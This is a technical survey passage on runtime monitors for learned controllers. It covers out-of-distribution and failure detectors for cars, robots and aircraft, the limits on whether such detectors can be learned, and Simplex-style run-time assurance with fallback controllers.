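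The results also suggest that the exchangeability assumption fails. With N = 20, the SVDD detector produced one false alarm at a threshold of 16 on the logarithm of the evidence, which corresponds to a capital of about 9 million if the logarithm is natural. If the data were exchangeable, fewer than one window in 9 million should reach that level, but the familiar episodes contained only about 15,000 windows.

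Statisticians have worked out how far the guarantee weakens. Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, give each past score a weight w_i between 0 and 1 and apply this limit:

P(false alarm) ≤ α + Σ w_i d_i / (W + 1)

Here α is the intended false-alarm rate, W is the sum of the weights, and d_i measures how much the probability of the whole sequence changes if the newest score trades places with the i-th. For exchangeable data, every d_i is zero. If every d_i were 0.05, an intended rate of 1% could become almost 6%, or about 4,300 false alarms an hour at 20 images a second. The d_i values are rarely known, so the method learns weights that keep recent p-values evenly spread. When the signal repeats, it gives more weight to past errors from the same part of the cycle.

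This method uses forecasting errors as scores. A time-series foundation model, trained on a large collection of many kinds of signals, predicts a sensor's next values without further training. This suits a factory that has just installed a sensor and has little data from it. The method still needs some history, because the weights must add up to more than 99 for it to work at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

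A learned system can also break the assumption on its own. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines models that keep adapting during use while a martingale monitors them through the scores they produce. Each adaptation can change the later scores, even if the surroundings stay the same.

### What other detectors read

Both of Cai and Koutsoukos's scores use only the camera image, so such a detector can monitor any controller, even one whose inner workings the manufacturer keeps secret. But it may react to details that don't matter to the controller, such as the speed-limit sign. Another weakness is that a powerful autoencoder may reconstruct unfamiliar images well.

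Other detectors use the controller's internal features, the numbers its layers calculate before the output. A common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which is Hotelling's T² calculated from these features, with their mean and covariance taken from the training data. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) applies it to the last layer of vision-language-action models for robots. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) instead uses features from successful runs to train one network to imitate another whose weights are random and fixed. The imitation is usually worse on unfamiliar features, so the method uses its error as the score and adds it up over a sliding window.

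Features can also come from a general-purpose vision model. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that the features of DINOv2, a large pretrained image model, separate unfamiliar images well without adjustment. Further training on the in-distribution images made detection worse on three of four test sets. A possible reason is that training for one task discards features that the task doesn't need but that may reveal an unfamiliar object.

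Detectors that read only a controller's outputs need little compute. The standard example uses the largest softmax value, which requires a classifier, so it doesn't work for a network that outputs a single distance or braking force. *VLA-FAIL* monitors robot controllers that plan several actions at a time and replan before they have finished, so that successive plans overlap. If the plans differ for the same future moment, the detector treats this as a sign of failure. It would miss a controller whose plans are consistently wrong.

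The remaining family measures disagreement. Developers train several models on different samples of the same data and calculate how far their predictions ŷ_m spread around the average ȳ:

score = (1/M) Σ ‖ŷ_m − ȳ‖²

The training data push the models toward similar outputs where examples are plentiful, but the models can differ more elsewhere. Running M models takes about M times as much computation as running one, and all of them may make the same mistake. Richter and Roy's doubts about very unfamiliar inputs also apply here.

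### Policies learned by trial and error

Researchers call trial-and-error training reinforcement learning, and a controller trained in this way a policy. There are no correct labels to define what is familiar. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of change. A sensory anomaly alters the observations but not the world, as a smudged lens does. A semantic anomaly alters how the world responds to actions, as a change in gravity would. (This is a different use of "semantic" from the one in image classification, where it refers to new categories.)

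A detector that reads single observations may not notice a semantic anomaly until it has pushed the system into unfamiliar states. Many detectors for policies therefore read transitions, which consist of a state s_t, an action a_t and the next state s_{t+1}. The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), which Haider and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains several networks to predict the next state, draws a number of predictions ŝ from them, and scores the smallest error:

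score = min ‖s_{t+1} − ŝ‖²

The score is high only if every prediction is far from what happened. This score is the residual from 1970s fault detection, with learned networks replacing the engineers' equations.

Haider and colleagues tested detectors on a robot arm with a box that started near the table's edge. The starting position was unusual, but the box moved as it had in training. A detector that compared single states with the training data had an AUROC of 0.83, and PEDM had 0.77.

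Nasvytis and colleagues found a change that PEDM could hardly detect. They trained policies with random noise that was independent at each step. At a random moment they kept the amount of noise the same but made each value depend on an earlier one:

Y_t = φ Y_{t−1} + ε_t

A smudge on a lens has a similar effect because it distorts every image in the same way. Any single step looks normal, so a detector that judges one step at a time has little to detect. PEDM's average AUROC was 0.59 when the noise affected the observations and 0.57 when it affected the dynamics.

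Nasvytis and colleagues' detector, DEXTER, reads each sensor's values from the last ten steps. It calculates hundreds of statistics for this window, such as peaks and correlations between steps, and passes them to an isolation forest. The forest repeatedly splits the data at random values and counts a point as anomalous if it takes only a few splits to isolate. DEXTER had the highest AUROC in 28 of the 30 settings with this kind of noise in the observations or dynamics, although in some of them it was close to chance.

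The ranking reversed for large, sudden changes. When a strong force pushed on a simulated cart balancing a pole, PEDM had an AUROC of 1.0 and its CUSUM version raised an alarm after about one step. DEXTER had an AUROC of 0.56, and its CUSUM version generally raised no alarm before the episode ended. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest using both detectors.

The CUSUM version of DEXTER also avoids part of the problem with video frames, because it sets its threshold using whole episodes, which can be exchangeable even if the steps within them are not. It records the highest sum reached in each of many normal episodes and sets the threshold so that only 1% of these maximums exceed it. Setting the threshold well takes a few hundred episodes, and the resulting false-alarm rate is per episode, which is of limited use for a drive of unknown length.

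### Recent detectors and a fault in their tests

DEXTER's hundreds of statistics are slow to calculate. In *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) replaced them with the average of the window and a measure of how similar the latest value is to the earlier ones. They report that their detector uses about 600 times less computation than DEXTER and is on average about 5 percentage points more accurate than strong existing detectors.

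*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in a simulated lunar lander. For noisy or missing sensor readings, the best detector had an AUROC above 0.99. For observations that arrived a few steps late, the best AUROC was only 0.70, because a late observation is itself familiar. The hardest anomaly to detect was a change in the dynamics that occurred only when the lander fired its main engine, much as worn brakes show only when the car brakes. The best AUROC for that change was 0.64.

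The benchmark also exposed a fault in earlier tests. A detector's score may drift upwards during an episode even if nothing is wrong, for example because the last moments of a landing are harder to predict. Researchers often introduced an anomaly partway through an episode and compared the scores before and after, so the drift looked like detection. Mittag and colleagues instead compared each score with the score at the same step of a normal run that began identically, and one detector's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54.

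A larger study, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), tested 15 detectors in six simulated environments. When the researchers labelled the later part of entirely normal runs as anomalous, eight detectors appeared to detect anomalies.

Their own detector had the highest average AUROC, 0.958 against 0.917 for PEDM, and took under 2 microseconds per step against PEDM's 222. It predicts each transition both forwards and backwards in time and compares the two probabilities. But a control version that predicted only forwards had an AUROC that was not significantly different, and it raised alarms sooner, so they recommend the simpler version. Its score is the improbability of the transition:

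score = −log q(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

The detector then measures how far this value is from normal for that step of the episode and averages that distance over the last 20 steps. In the two-way version, at medium severity, averaging over 20 steps instead of using one raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 and lengthened the delay from 2.2 steps to 6.2. Comparing each value with what is normal for its step works because every episode starts in a similar way and has a fixed maximum length. Step 300 of one landing therefore resembles step 300 of another, which needn't be true of the 300th images from two car journeys.

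The main comparison is also easier than the full list of anomalies. It covers only the four kinds whose severity Mittag and colleagues could set reliably in every environment. It leaves out late observations, on which the two-way detector had an AUROC of only about 0.68 in the lunar lander. The study set thresholds so that about 5% of normal steps would trigger an alarm. For a controller that acts 20 times a second, that would be about 3,600 false alarms an hour.

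## Do detectors catch the inputs on which the controller fails?

Cai and Koutsoukos's detector raised an alarm in all 105 episodes in which an attack misled a steering network, but the car did not crash in 36 of them. The detector recognised unfamiliar images in every episode, but as a predictor of crashes it gave 36 false alarms. The test also doesn't show whether it would catch a crash caused by a familiar image. A hazard budget depends on how well alarms match failures, which most detector research doesn't measure.

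### A perfect detector of unfamiliar images

Guérin and colleagues would judge a monitor by whether it catches the model's errors, and they regard OOD detection as only a proxy for this. If a detector flags unfamiliar inputs that the model handles well, it makes the system less available without making it safer. It also raises no alarm when the model fails on familiar inputs.

Researchers tested how many of a network's errors a perfect OOD detector would catch. They used two network designs and trained each separately on three sets of small images: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which show objects, and SVHN, which shows house numbers. They then mixed each set's test images with nine kinds of OOD image, giving 54 combinations. Three kinds came from datasets with new classes, three were distorted (brighter, blurred or pixelated), and three contained adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes calculated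 to make a network fail. Because the researchers knew which images were OOD, they could simulate a detector that flagged all of those and nothing else.

In tests with new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors in at least half of the 18 combinations. It missed more in tests with distortions and attacks. Its alarms on new classes were always justified, since a network can't correctly classify an image from a class it never learned, but many of its alarms on distorted or attacked images were for images the network had classified correctly.

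The share of errors caught also depends on how many OOD images the test contains. Suppose a network is right on 94% of familiar images, and the test has 10,000 familiar images and 10,000 from new classes. The network gets 600 familiar images wrong and all 10,000 new-class images wrong, so a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of the 10,600 errors. If the test has only 100 images from new classes, the detector catches 100 of 700 errors, or 14%. Unfamiliar inputs are presumably rare in service, so even a perfect detector might miss most of a controller's errors. In the hazard budget, errors on familiar inputs belong to h_in, which an OOD detector doesn't reduce.

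Guérin and colleagues then compared six real detectors, and the ranking changed when they counted the errors caught instead of the OOD images caught. One of the six, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the internal values that training images produce and rejects anything outside them. It caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of OOD images, so a developer who relied on the usual benchmarks might have passed it over. The researchers also improved a simple version of it by leaving out training images that the network misclassified. This raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of justified alarms stayed at about 68%.

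Unfamiliarity is still useful for choosing test data. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, recommend judging a monitor by the errors it catches, but testing it against every threat the safety analysis identifies, such as new objects, bad weather and failing sensors. A monitor may be good at catching errors caused by one of these threats and poor at catching errors caused by the others.

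### Three monitors for a runway detector

Dario and colleagues tested monitors in this way on a network that draws a box around the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained the network, a small version of the widely used object detector YOLOv5, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway or drew any box whose overlap with the true box was less than 70% of the area the two covered together.

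Each image passed through three monitors in turn:

1. The ODD monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with a permitted approach cone. For example, the aircraft must be within 3 nautical miles of the runway and roll no more than 10° to either side.
2. The OOD monitor measures an image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied its pixel values are) and amount of edges. It rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
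3. The model-scope monitor works like Outside-the-Box. It rejects a detection if the network's internal values lie outside the boxes drawn around those from correct detections in training.

The researchers used three measures, each a share of all n images:

- safety gain = (wrong answers rejected) / n
- residual hazard = (wrong answers accepted) / n
- availability cost = (right answers rejected) / n

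The safety gain and residual hazard add up to the network's error rate without monitors. The table's last column, calculated from the other three, gives the error rate among the images the monitors accepted.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
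| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and model scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

All three monitors together cut the residual hazard from 20.2% to 10.5%. They also wrongly rejected 31.1% of the images, which is 39% of the network's correct answers.

Much of the reduction in hazard came from rejecting so many images. The three monitors together rejected 40.8% of them, and rejecting that many at random would have left a residual hazard of about 12%. Of the images that passed all three, 17.7% were still errors, compared with 20% of all images. The OOD monitor alone did little better than chance, since 21% of the images it rejected were errors. The model-scope monitor was more selective, and 38% of the images it rejected were errors.

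These figures are a little unfair to two of the monitors. The ODD monitor should reject an image from outside the approach cone even if the network finds the runway, because it is not meant to predict errors. Dario and colleagues chose a simple OOD monitor to illustrate the principle, so a better one might be more selective. An aircraft takes many images during an approach and can do without some of them, although similar consecutive images would probably be rejected together.

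### Removing the hazard by rejecting nearly everything

Dario and colleagues also distorted the test images in five ways, each at three strengths. Some of the results are below.

| Distortion | Errors without a monitor | Residual hazard with OOD monitor | Availability cost of OOD monitor | Residual hazard with model-scope monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, weak | 31.9% | 0.0% | 67.9% | 28.0% |
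| Defocus blur, medium | 42.1% | 0.0% | 57.9% | 32.7% |
| Fog, strong | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% | 21.3% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 32.6% |

With weak noise, the OOD monitor removed all the hazard by rejecting 99.8% of the images, although the network was right on 68% of them. A monitor that rejected every image without examining it would also have a residual hazard of zero. A low residual hazard therefore means little unless developers also report the availability cost.

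The researchers consider these rejection rates acceptable because such distortions are rare in practice. In addition, the written ODD excludes fog, so an alarm in fog is correct even if the network can still find the runway. The ODD monitor couldn't raise this alarm because it checked only the aircraft's position and attitude.

Medium frosted blur nearly doubled the network's error rate, but the OOD monitor rejected only 19% of the blurred images, the same share as for undistorted ones. The blur presumably had little effect on the four properties that the monitor measures.

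The model-scope monitor was the most selective on ordinary images but was weak on distorted ones. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of the images, and the monitor caught only about 6% of those errors. The monitor relies on the network's internal values, which the noise also disrupts. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images before using it. They conclude that the availability achieved with current monitors is still "insufficient for deployment in safety-critical systems".

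### Why foreign images can look more likely

More sophisticated detectors may do better than this simple one, but research has found some fundamental limits. Bishop (1994) proposed distrusting a network where the density of the training data is low. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the idea with deep generative models, networks that learn to estimate the density of images.

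Researchers trained a generative model on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle images, then tested it on house numbers from SVHN. The model assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 images. The average was 2.39 bits per dimension for house numbers and 3.46 for CIFAR-10 test images, where a lower figure means a higher density. Each image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image, which makes the density of a typical house number about 2^3,300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image. Three kinds of generative model had this fault, and it also appeared with other pairs of datasets. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher densities to CIFAR-10 images.

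*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) reports that new images are particularly likely to receive misleadingly high densities when they are simpler than the training images. A normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, with standard deviation 1 in each, illustrates how this can happen. The density is highest at the centre, but almost every sample lies about 55 units away, because small deviations in thousands of dimensions add up. A point at the centre would therefore be very unusual, yet a detector that rejects only low-density inputs would accept it. Fog might have a similar effect on a driving system by removing detail from the road scene.

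A detector could also flag unusually high densities. But Li and colleagues point out that a typical density can be defined in several ways, that these definitions can lead to very different detectors, and that choosing among them can be arbitrary.

They also argue that density alone is the wrong quantity. The probability that an input x is OOD depends on a ratio:

p(x | OOD) / p(x)

Developers can use training data to estimate p(x), the density of familiar inputs, but not the density of OOD inputs. In Li and colleagues' example, familiar and OOD values follow normal distributions with means 0 and 2, both with standard deviation 1. A detector that uses the exact density of the familiar values has an AUROC of about 0.86. One that uses a wrong model, with a mean far to the left, reaches 0.92. The wrong model works better because it assigns lower density to larger values, and the OOD values here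 tend to be larger. If the OOD values had a mean of −2 instead, the same model would do much worse than chance. The best detector therefore depends on OOD data that developers don't have.

### When can a detector be learned?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when any algorithm could succeed using familiar examples alone. Let S be n training examples, A(S) the detector that an algorithm builds from them, and R its expected loss on a mixture of familiar and OOD inputs. Detection is learnable if

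E[R(A(S)) − lowest possible R] ≤ ε(n)

where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. The same algorithm must achieve this for every pair of familiar and OOD distributions under consideration.

Fang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can learn a near-optimal detector for every possible pair of familiar and out-of-distribution (OOD) distributions, because the two may overlap. For example, suppose drizzle appears in 10% of familiar images and 50% of OOD images, and the detector can't distinguish one drizzle image from another. If 1% of the images in service are OOD, 9.9% of all images are familiar drizzle and 0.5% are OOD drizzle, so the detector should accept drizzle. If half the images are OOD, the figures are 5% and 25%, so it should reject drizzle. The training data are the same in both cases, so more data wouldn't help the algorithm choose.

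Detection can be impossible even when familiar and OOD inputs don't overlap. Fang and colleagues proved that detectors built from ordinary fully connected networks can learn to handle all non-overlapping pairs of familiar and OOD distributions only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but the number of possible 32-by-32 colour images has about 7,400 digits, so the result offers little practical reassurance. But they also found that detection is learnable when OOD images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar limits for AUROC. Both versions conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

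Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They show that detection is learnable if every OOD input is more than a known distance τ from the in-distribution region, though they confirm that a lack of overlap alone is not enough. With such a gap, a detector can accept only inputs within τ of a training example. It then never accepts an OOD input, and it raises fewer false alarms on familiar inputs as the examples fill the region. If the region is also limited in size, developers can work out in advance how many examples they need.

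Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on benchmarks because the datasets have convenient properties, such as a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Driving conditions often lack this gap. In the braking experiment, for instance, the rain increased gradually from familiar to unfamiliar levels. Filling a region of the input space with examples is also impractical when each input has thousands of dimensions.

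### What a classifier's own signals can reveal

Li and colleagues argue that detectors based on a classifier's internal features or confidence don't measure whether an input is out of distribution. Features show whether the network represents an input unusually, and confidence shows how clearly it favors one known class over the others.

To estimate roughly the best that a feature-based detector could do, they trained a simple linear classifier on features from both familiar and OOD images. They called it an "oracle" because a real detector never has these OOD examples. The familiar images came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the OOD images showed similar but new classes. Even with features from the largest version of DINOv2, the oracle's AUROC was below 95%.

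Real detectors did worse, partly because they used features irrelevant to the OOD images. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful features, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best features for detecting one OOD dataset could worsen detection of another, so developers can't choose the best features without knowing what they will need to detect.

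Confidence-based detectors accepted more than 60% of OOD images, on average across 14 models, when their thresholds were set to accept 95% of familiar images. They also tended to flag familiar photographs that showed several objects, because more than one label could be right.

Li and colleagues tested several common remedies:

- They added an "anything else" class to a network that recognised keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as its examples. The network then rejected bottles and cans but often failed to reject hamsters and mice.
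- They trained a network to be uncertain about a set of outside images. This improved detection of most new classes, but accuracy on distorted images of known classes fell by more than 10%.
- They measured uncertainty about the network's weights, which is also the purpose of training several models and comparing their answers. It became less useful as the amount of familiar training data grew, because the possible models came to agree everywhere, including on OOD images.

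Li and colleagues' criticism differs from that of Guérin and colleagues, and the two sometimes conflict. If a network is unsure about an ordinary photograph of several objects, Li and colleagues count an alarm as a mistake because the photograph is familiar, while Guérin and colleagues would count it as correct if the network chose the wrong label. Poor OOD detection therefore doesn't always mean poor error detection. Both criticisms apply when the network confidently represents a new object as a known one. For example, a driving network that mistakes a mattress for road might produce neither unusual features nor low confidence.

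### Combining monitors

One response is to use several monitors that detect different problems. In the runway test, three monitors had safety gains of 4.6%, 4.1% and 4.0% separately and 9.7% together. The separate gains add up to 12.7%, so the monitors mostly caught different errors. Their false alarms were also mostly different, so the availability cost rose to 31.1%.

On ordinary images, adding the OOD monitor to the other two lowered the residual hazard from 12.7% to 10.5% but wrongly rejected another 10.8% of the images. It therefore rejected nearly five correct answers for each additional error it caught, about the same ratio as rejecting at random from the images the other two accepted. The stronger argument for including it is that it caught most of the errors on many of the distorted images, where the model-scope monitor missed them.

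*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* proposes a feature check that could also be added, since it is meant for images that look normal and produce a confident answer.

### Predicting failure directly

Developers can also train a monitor to predict failure itself. This seems well suited to vision-language-action models, because people often give them new tasks. According to *SAFE* (2025), such models succeed on as many as 80–90% of attempts at tasks from their training and 30–60% of attempts at new ones. A detector that treated every new task as a failure would therefore stop many attempts that would have succeeded.

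*SAFE* describes a small network that reads the internal features of the model controlling the robot and outputs a failure score. The network was trained on recorded attempts at many tasks to give higher scores during failed attempts and lower scores during successful ones. Each attempt was labelled as a whole, without marking when it went wrong. For one robot model, the features from failed attempts at different tasks clustered in the same region. In one example, the features entered this region when the robot dropped a pot.

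The developers tested the method on three robot models in simulation and kept some tasks out of the detector's training. These are some of the average AUROCs:

| Detector | Tasks used in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| *SAFE*, simplest version | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Nearest neighbours, by angle between features | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| logpZO, a density-based score | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.80 | 0.67 |

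All four methods did about equally well on known tasks, but the performance of *SAFE* dropped the least on new ones. This is good evidence that signs of failure can carry over between tasks. In two of the four test settings, though, another method did slightly better on new tasks. The tests also define failure only as not finishing the task, which is often harmless.

This approach needs examples of failure. A robot can drop pots in a simulator, but a car maker can't collect thousands of real crashes, and past failures may not resemble future ones. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by training their detector, FAIL-Detect, only on successful runs. It scores how far a robot's observations or planned actions depart from those runs and compares the score with a conformal threshold that varies during the task. They report that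 it found failures faster and more accurately than earlier methods, in simulation and on real robots.

FAIL-Detect is still an OOD detector, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, so it can mistake an unusual success for a failure. In one of their tests, a robot trained to clean up spills with white and grey towels sometimes succeeded with a green one. The method is closer to failure prediction because the researchers choose scores that separate successes from failures and judge them by how well they do so. The logpZO score in the table above comes from their work, and its lower result on new tasks suggests that learning from successes alone works less well when tasks change.

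### Monitoring the safety property itself

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, propose checking whether the system is about to break a safety rule, whether or not its inputs are familiar. They illustrate the difference with a simulated cart that balances a pole. The cart is safe if, for 20 time steps, the pole stays within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. They measure the safety margin as

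ρ = min over the 20 steps of min(12 − |angle|, 2.4 − |position|)

If the largest angle is 9 degrees and the largest displacement is 2.0 units, the margin is the smaller of 3 and 0.4, which is 0.4. A negative margin means the cart has broken the rule. The researchers changed the strength of gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many settings the cart's movements became very unlike those in training while the safety margin stayed high, so an OOD detector would have raised unnecessary alarms.

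For a moving vehicle, the monitor predicts the path over the next few seconds and calculates the margin along it. The prediction may be wrong in unfamiliar conditions, so the monitor gives a range of margins and adjusts its width as it learns how accurate it has been. It does this by changing the error rate δ_t that it uses to set the next range:

δ_{t+1} = δ_t + γ(δ − e_t)

Here δ is the intended long-run error rate, γ controls the speed of adjustment, and e_t is 1 if the true value fell outside the last range and 0 if it did not. With δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, each error lowers δ_t by 0.0095, which widens the next range, and each success raises it by 0.0005. Over a long run, the error rate approaches 5% however the inputs change. Ordinary conformal methods lack this guarantee because they assume that new data resemble the calibration data.

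The guarantee covers only the long-run average. With these settings and a starting rate of 0.05, it allows up to 146 errors in the first 1,000 steps, and they could all occur in the seconds before a collision. The ranges may also become so wide that the monitor raises constant alarms, so Lin and colleagues keep updating the path predictor as conditions change. They tested the method on a small-scale car avoiding fixed obstacles and a race car avoiding moving ones. They report that the method caught a high share of the safety violations in good time, with fewer false alarms than without the updates.

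Their monitor assumes error-free knowledge of the map, the vehicle's state and every obstacle. This is reasonable for studying prediction separately, but it leaves out perception, where many learned controllers fail. When heavy rain made Cai and Koutsoukos's network misjudge a distance by almost 11 m, a monitor using the same estimate would have calculated the wrong margin. In Tempe, a monitor that relied on the Uber software's predicted paths would probably have found no danger until less than two seconds before the crash.

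## What should the system do after an alarm?

An alarm reduces risk only if the system can do something safer in the time left. In Tempe, Uber's software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when braking could no longer prevent the collision. Engineers therefore have to design the response together with the detector. Control engineers had worked out much of the method for doing this before anyone applied it to neural networks.

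### A simple controller in reserve

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the Simplex architecture in a 2001 article. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides named after the article, summarises its reasoning. One common way to make software reliable is to have separate teams write several versions and let the versions vote. But this divides the budget, so each version gets less work. In Sha's model, a program of fixed complexity works correctly with probability

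R = e^(−1/E)

where E is the development effort. With E = 10, a single program has a reliability of 0.905. If three teams each get a third of the effort, their programs have a reliability of 0.741, and a majority vote is right with probability 3(0.741)² − 2(0.741)³ = 0.833. The vote does worse even though the calculation generously assumes that the three programs fail independently. Sha proposed building one simple controller that engineers can verify thoroughly, and using it to guard a complex one:

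1. The complex controller, which may be a neural network, proposes a command.
2. A trusted monitor works out whether the command would keep the system inside the recovery region, which is the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep it within its safety limits.
3. If it would, the command goes through, even if nobody can tell whether it is the right one.
4. If it would not, the simple controller takes over.

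Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight software is new and complex, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. While the normal software is in control, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise.

Such designs are generally called run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes one that protected a human pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system predicted a collision with the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The monitor needed no model of the pilot. If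 a monitor likewise needs no model of a network, engineers can retrain the network without verifying the monitor again, although Hobbs and colleagues warn that they still need some confidence in the network itself.

The standards organisation ASTM has a standard practice for run-time assurance in drones, F3269, with editions in 2017 and 2021. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls these the first recommendations for certifying run-time assurance. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) explain in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* that the monitor compares the outputs of a "complex function" with preset limits and switches to a recovery function if the outputs exceed them. They add that few researchers have discussed using the architecture to check the function's inputs.

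Input checks matter most when perception is learned. A Simplex monitor needs the state of the system, such as its speed and its distance from an obstacle. If a network supplies the distance, a wrong estimate affects both the monitor and the controller. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector can flag the estimate as unreliable, but the fallback has to work without that estimate.

### The latest safe moment to switch

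The monitor can't wait until the system reaches a safety limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which has not crashed but can no longer avoid crashing. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle at distance D, the fallback can still work if

D ≥ v(t_d + t_r) + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t_d the detection delay, t_r the time from the alarm until the brakes act, and a the deceleration. Suppose the car travels at 25 m/s (90 km/h), detection takes 0.7 seconds, the brakes act 0.3 seconds later, and the car then slows at 6 m/s². These figures are illustrative. The first row of the table uses them, and each other row changes one.

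| Case | Distance during detection | Distance during reaction | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car brakes itself | 17.5 m | 7.5 m | 52 m | 77 m |
| Wet road, 4 m/s² | 17.5 m | 7.5 m | 78 m | 103 m |
| Person brakes after 2.5 s | 17.5 m | 62.5 m | 52 m | 132 m |
| Speed of 15 m/s | 10.5 m | 4.5 m | 19 m | 34 m |

If the obstacle is 100 m away when the unfamiliar images begin, the car stops in time only in the first and last cases. At 25 m/s on a dry road, braking takes 52 m and leaves 48 m, which the car covers in 1.9 seconds, so detection and reaction together can take no longer than that. A detector that combines more images to avoid false alarms may use up some of this time.

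The monitor also needs a trustworthy value for D. Engineers can take it from a separate sensor such as radar, or subtract a margin for error from the network's estimate.

For more complicated machines, engineers can calculate the recovery region in advance, or the monitor can repeatedly simulate the fallback from the current state. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a precalculated region is quick to check but often much smaller than the true one. Simulation adapts better to changing surroundings but becomes less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer.

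Engineers also have to decide when the main controller gets control back. If this happens as soon as the state is safe, the system may switch rapidly between the two controllers, which wears out parts and jolts passengers. A "latched" design keeps the fallback in control until a separate release condition holds.

### Keeping a taxiing aircraft on the runway

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme tested these ideas on a taxiing aircraft. Collins Aerospace and its university and research partners added run-time assurance to a Boeing platform whose network estimated the centreline's position from camera images to guide the steering. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a system like this one, with a camera on the wing and a network of about 100 layers. The network estimates the cross-track error (the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline) and the heading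 error (the angle between the aircraft and the centreline), and a conventional controller turns both into steering commands. The main hazard is running off the side of the runway, and *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) lists hidden runway markings among the possible causes.

Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes four monitors:

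- The GPS monitor calculates the cross-track error by adding up the aircraft's velocity over time. It is the preferred source.
- The computer vision monitor finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over when GPS is missing or less accurate, and it also corrects the GPS position.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, starting from the last good estimate. The system uses it only when the other two are unavailable.
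- The confidence monitor checks whether the network's input is representative of its training data.

The inertial monitor is a short-term measure because its errors grow quickly. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in the measured acceleration produces a position error of half a metre after ten seconds and 18 m after a minute.

One component selects the most reliable position estimate, and another commands the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt. The command depends partly on how far from the centreline the aircraft is likely to be when it stops. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, so it avoids some needless halts on the runway. With a deceleration of 2 m/s², for example, an aircraft needs 25 m to stop from 10 m/s but about 6 m from 5 m/s.

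Of the four monitors, only the confidence monitor detects unfamiliar inputs, and its stated purpose is to help the system recover from a temporary slowdown or halt. The position monitors trigger the intervention. This demands less of an OOD detector than preventing the hazard by itself. If it misses an unfamiliar image, the network may resume control too early, but the other monitors still check the aircraft's position.

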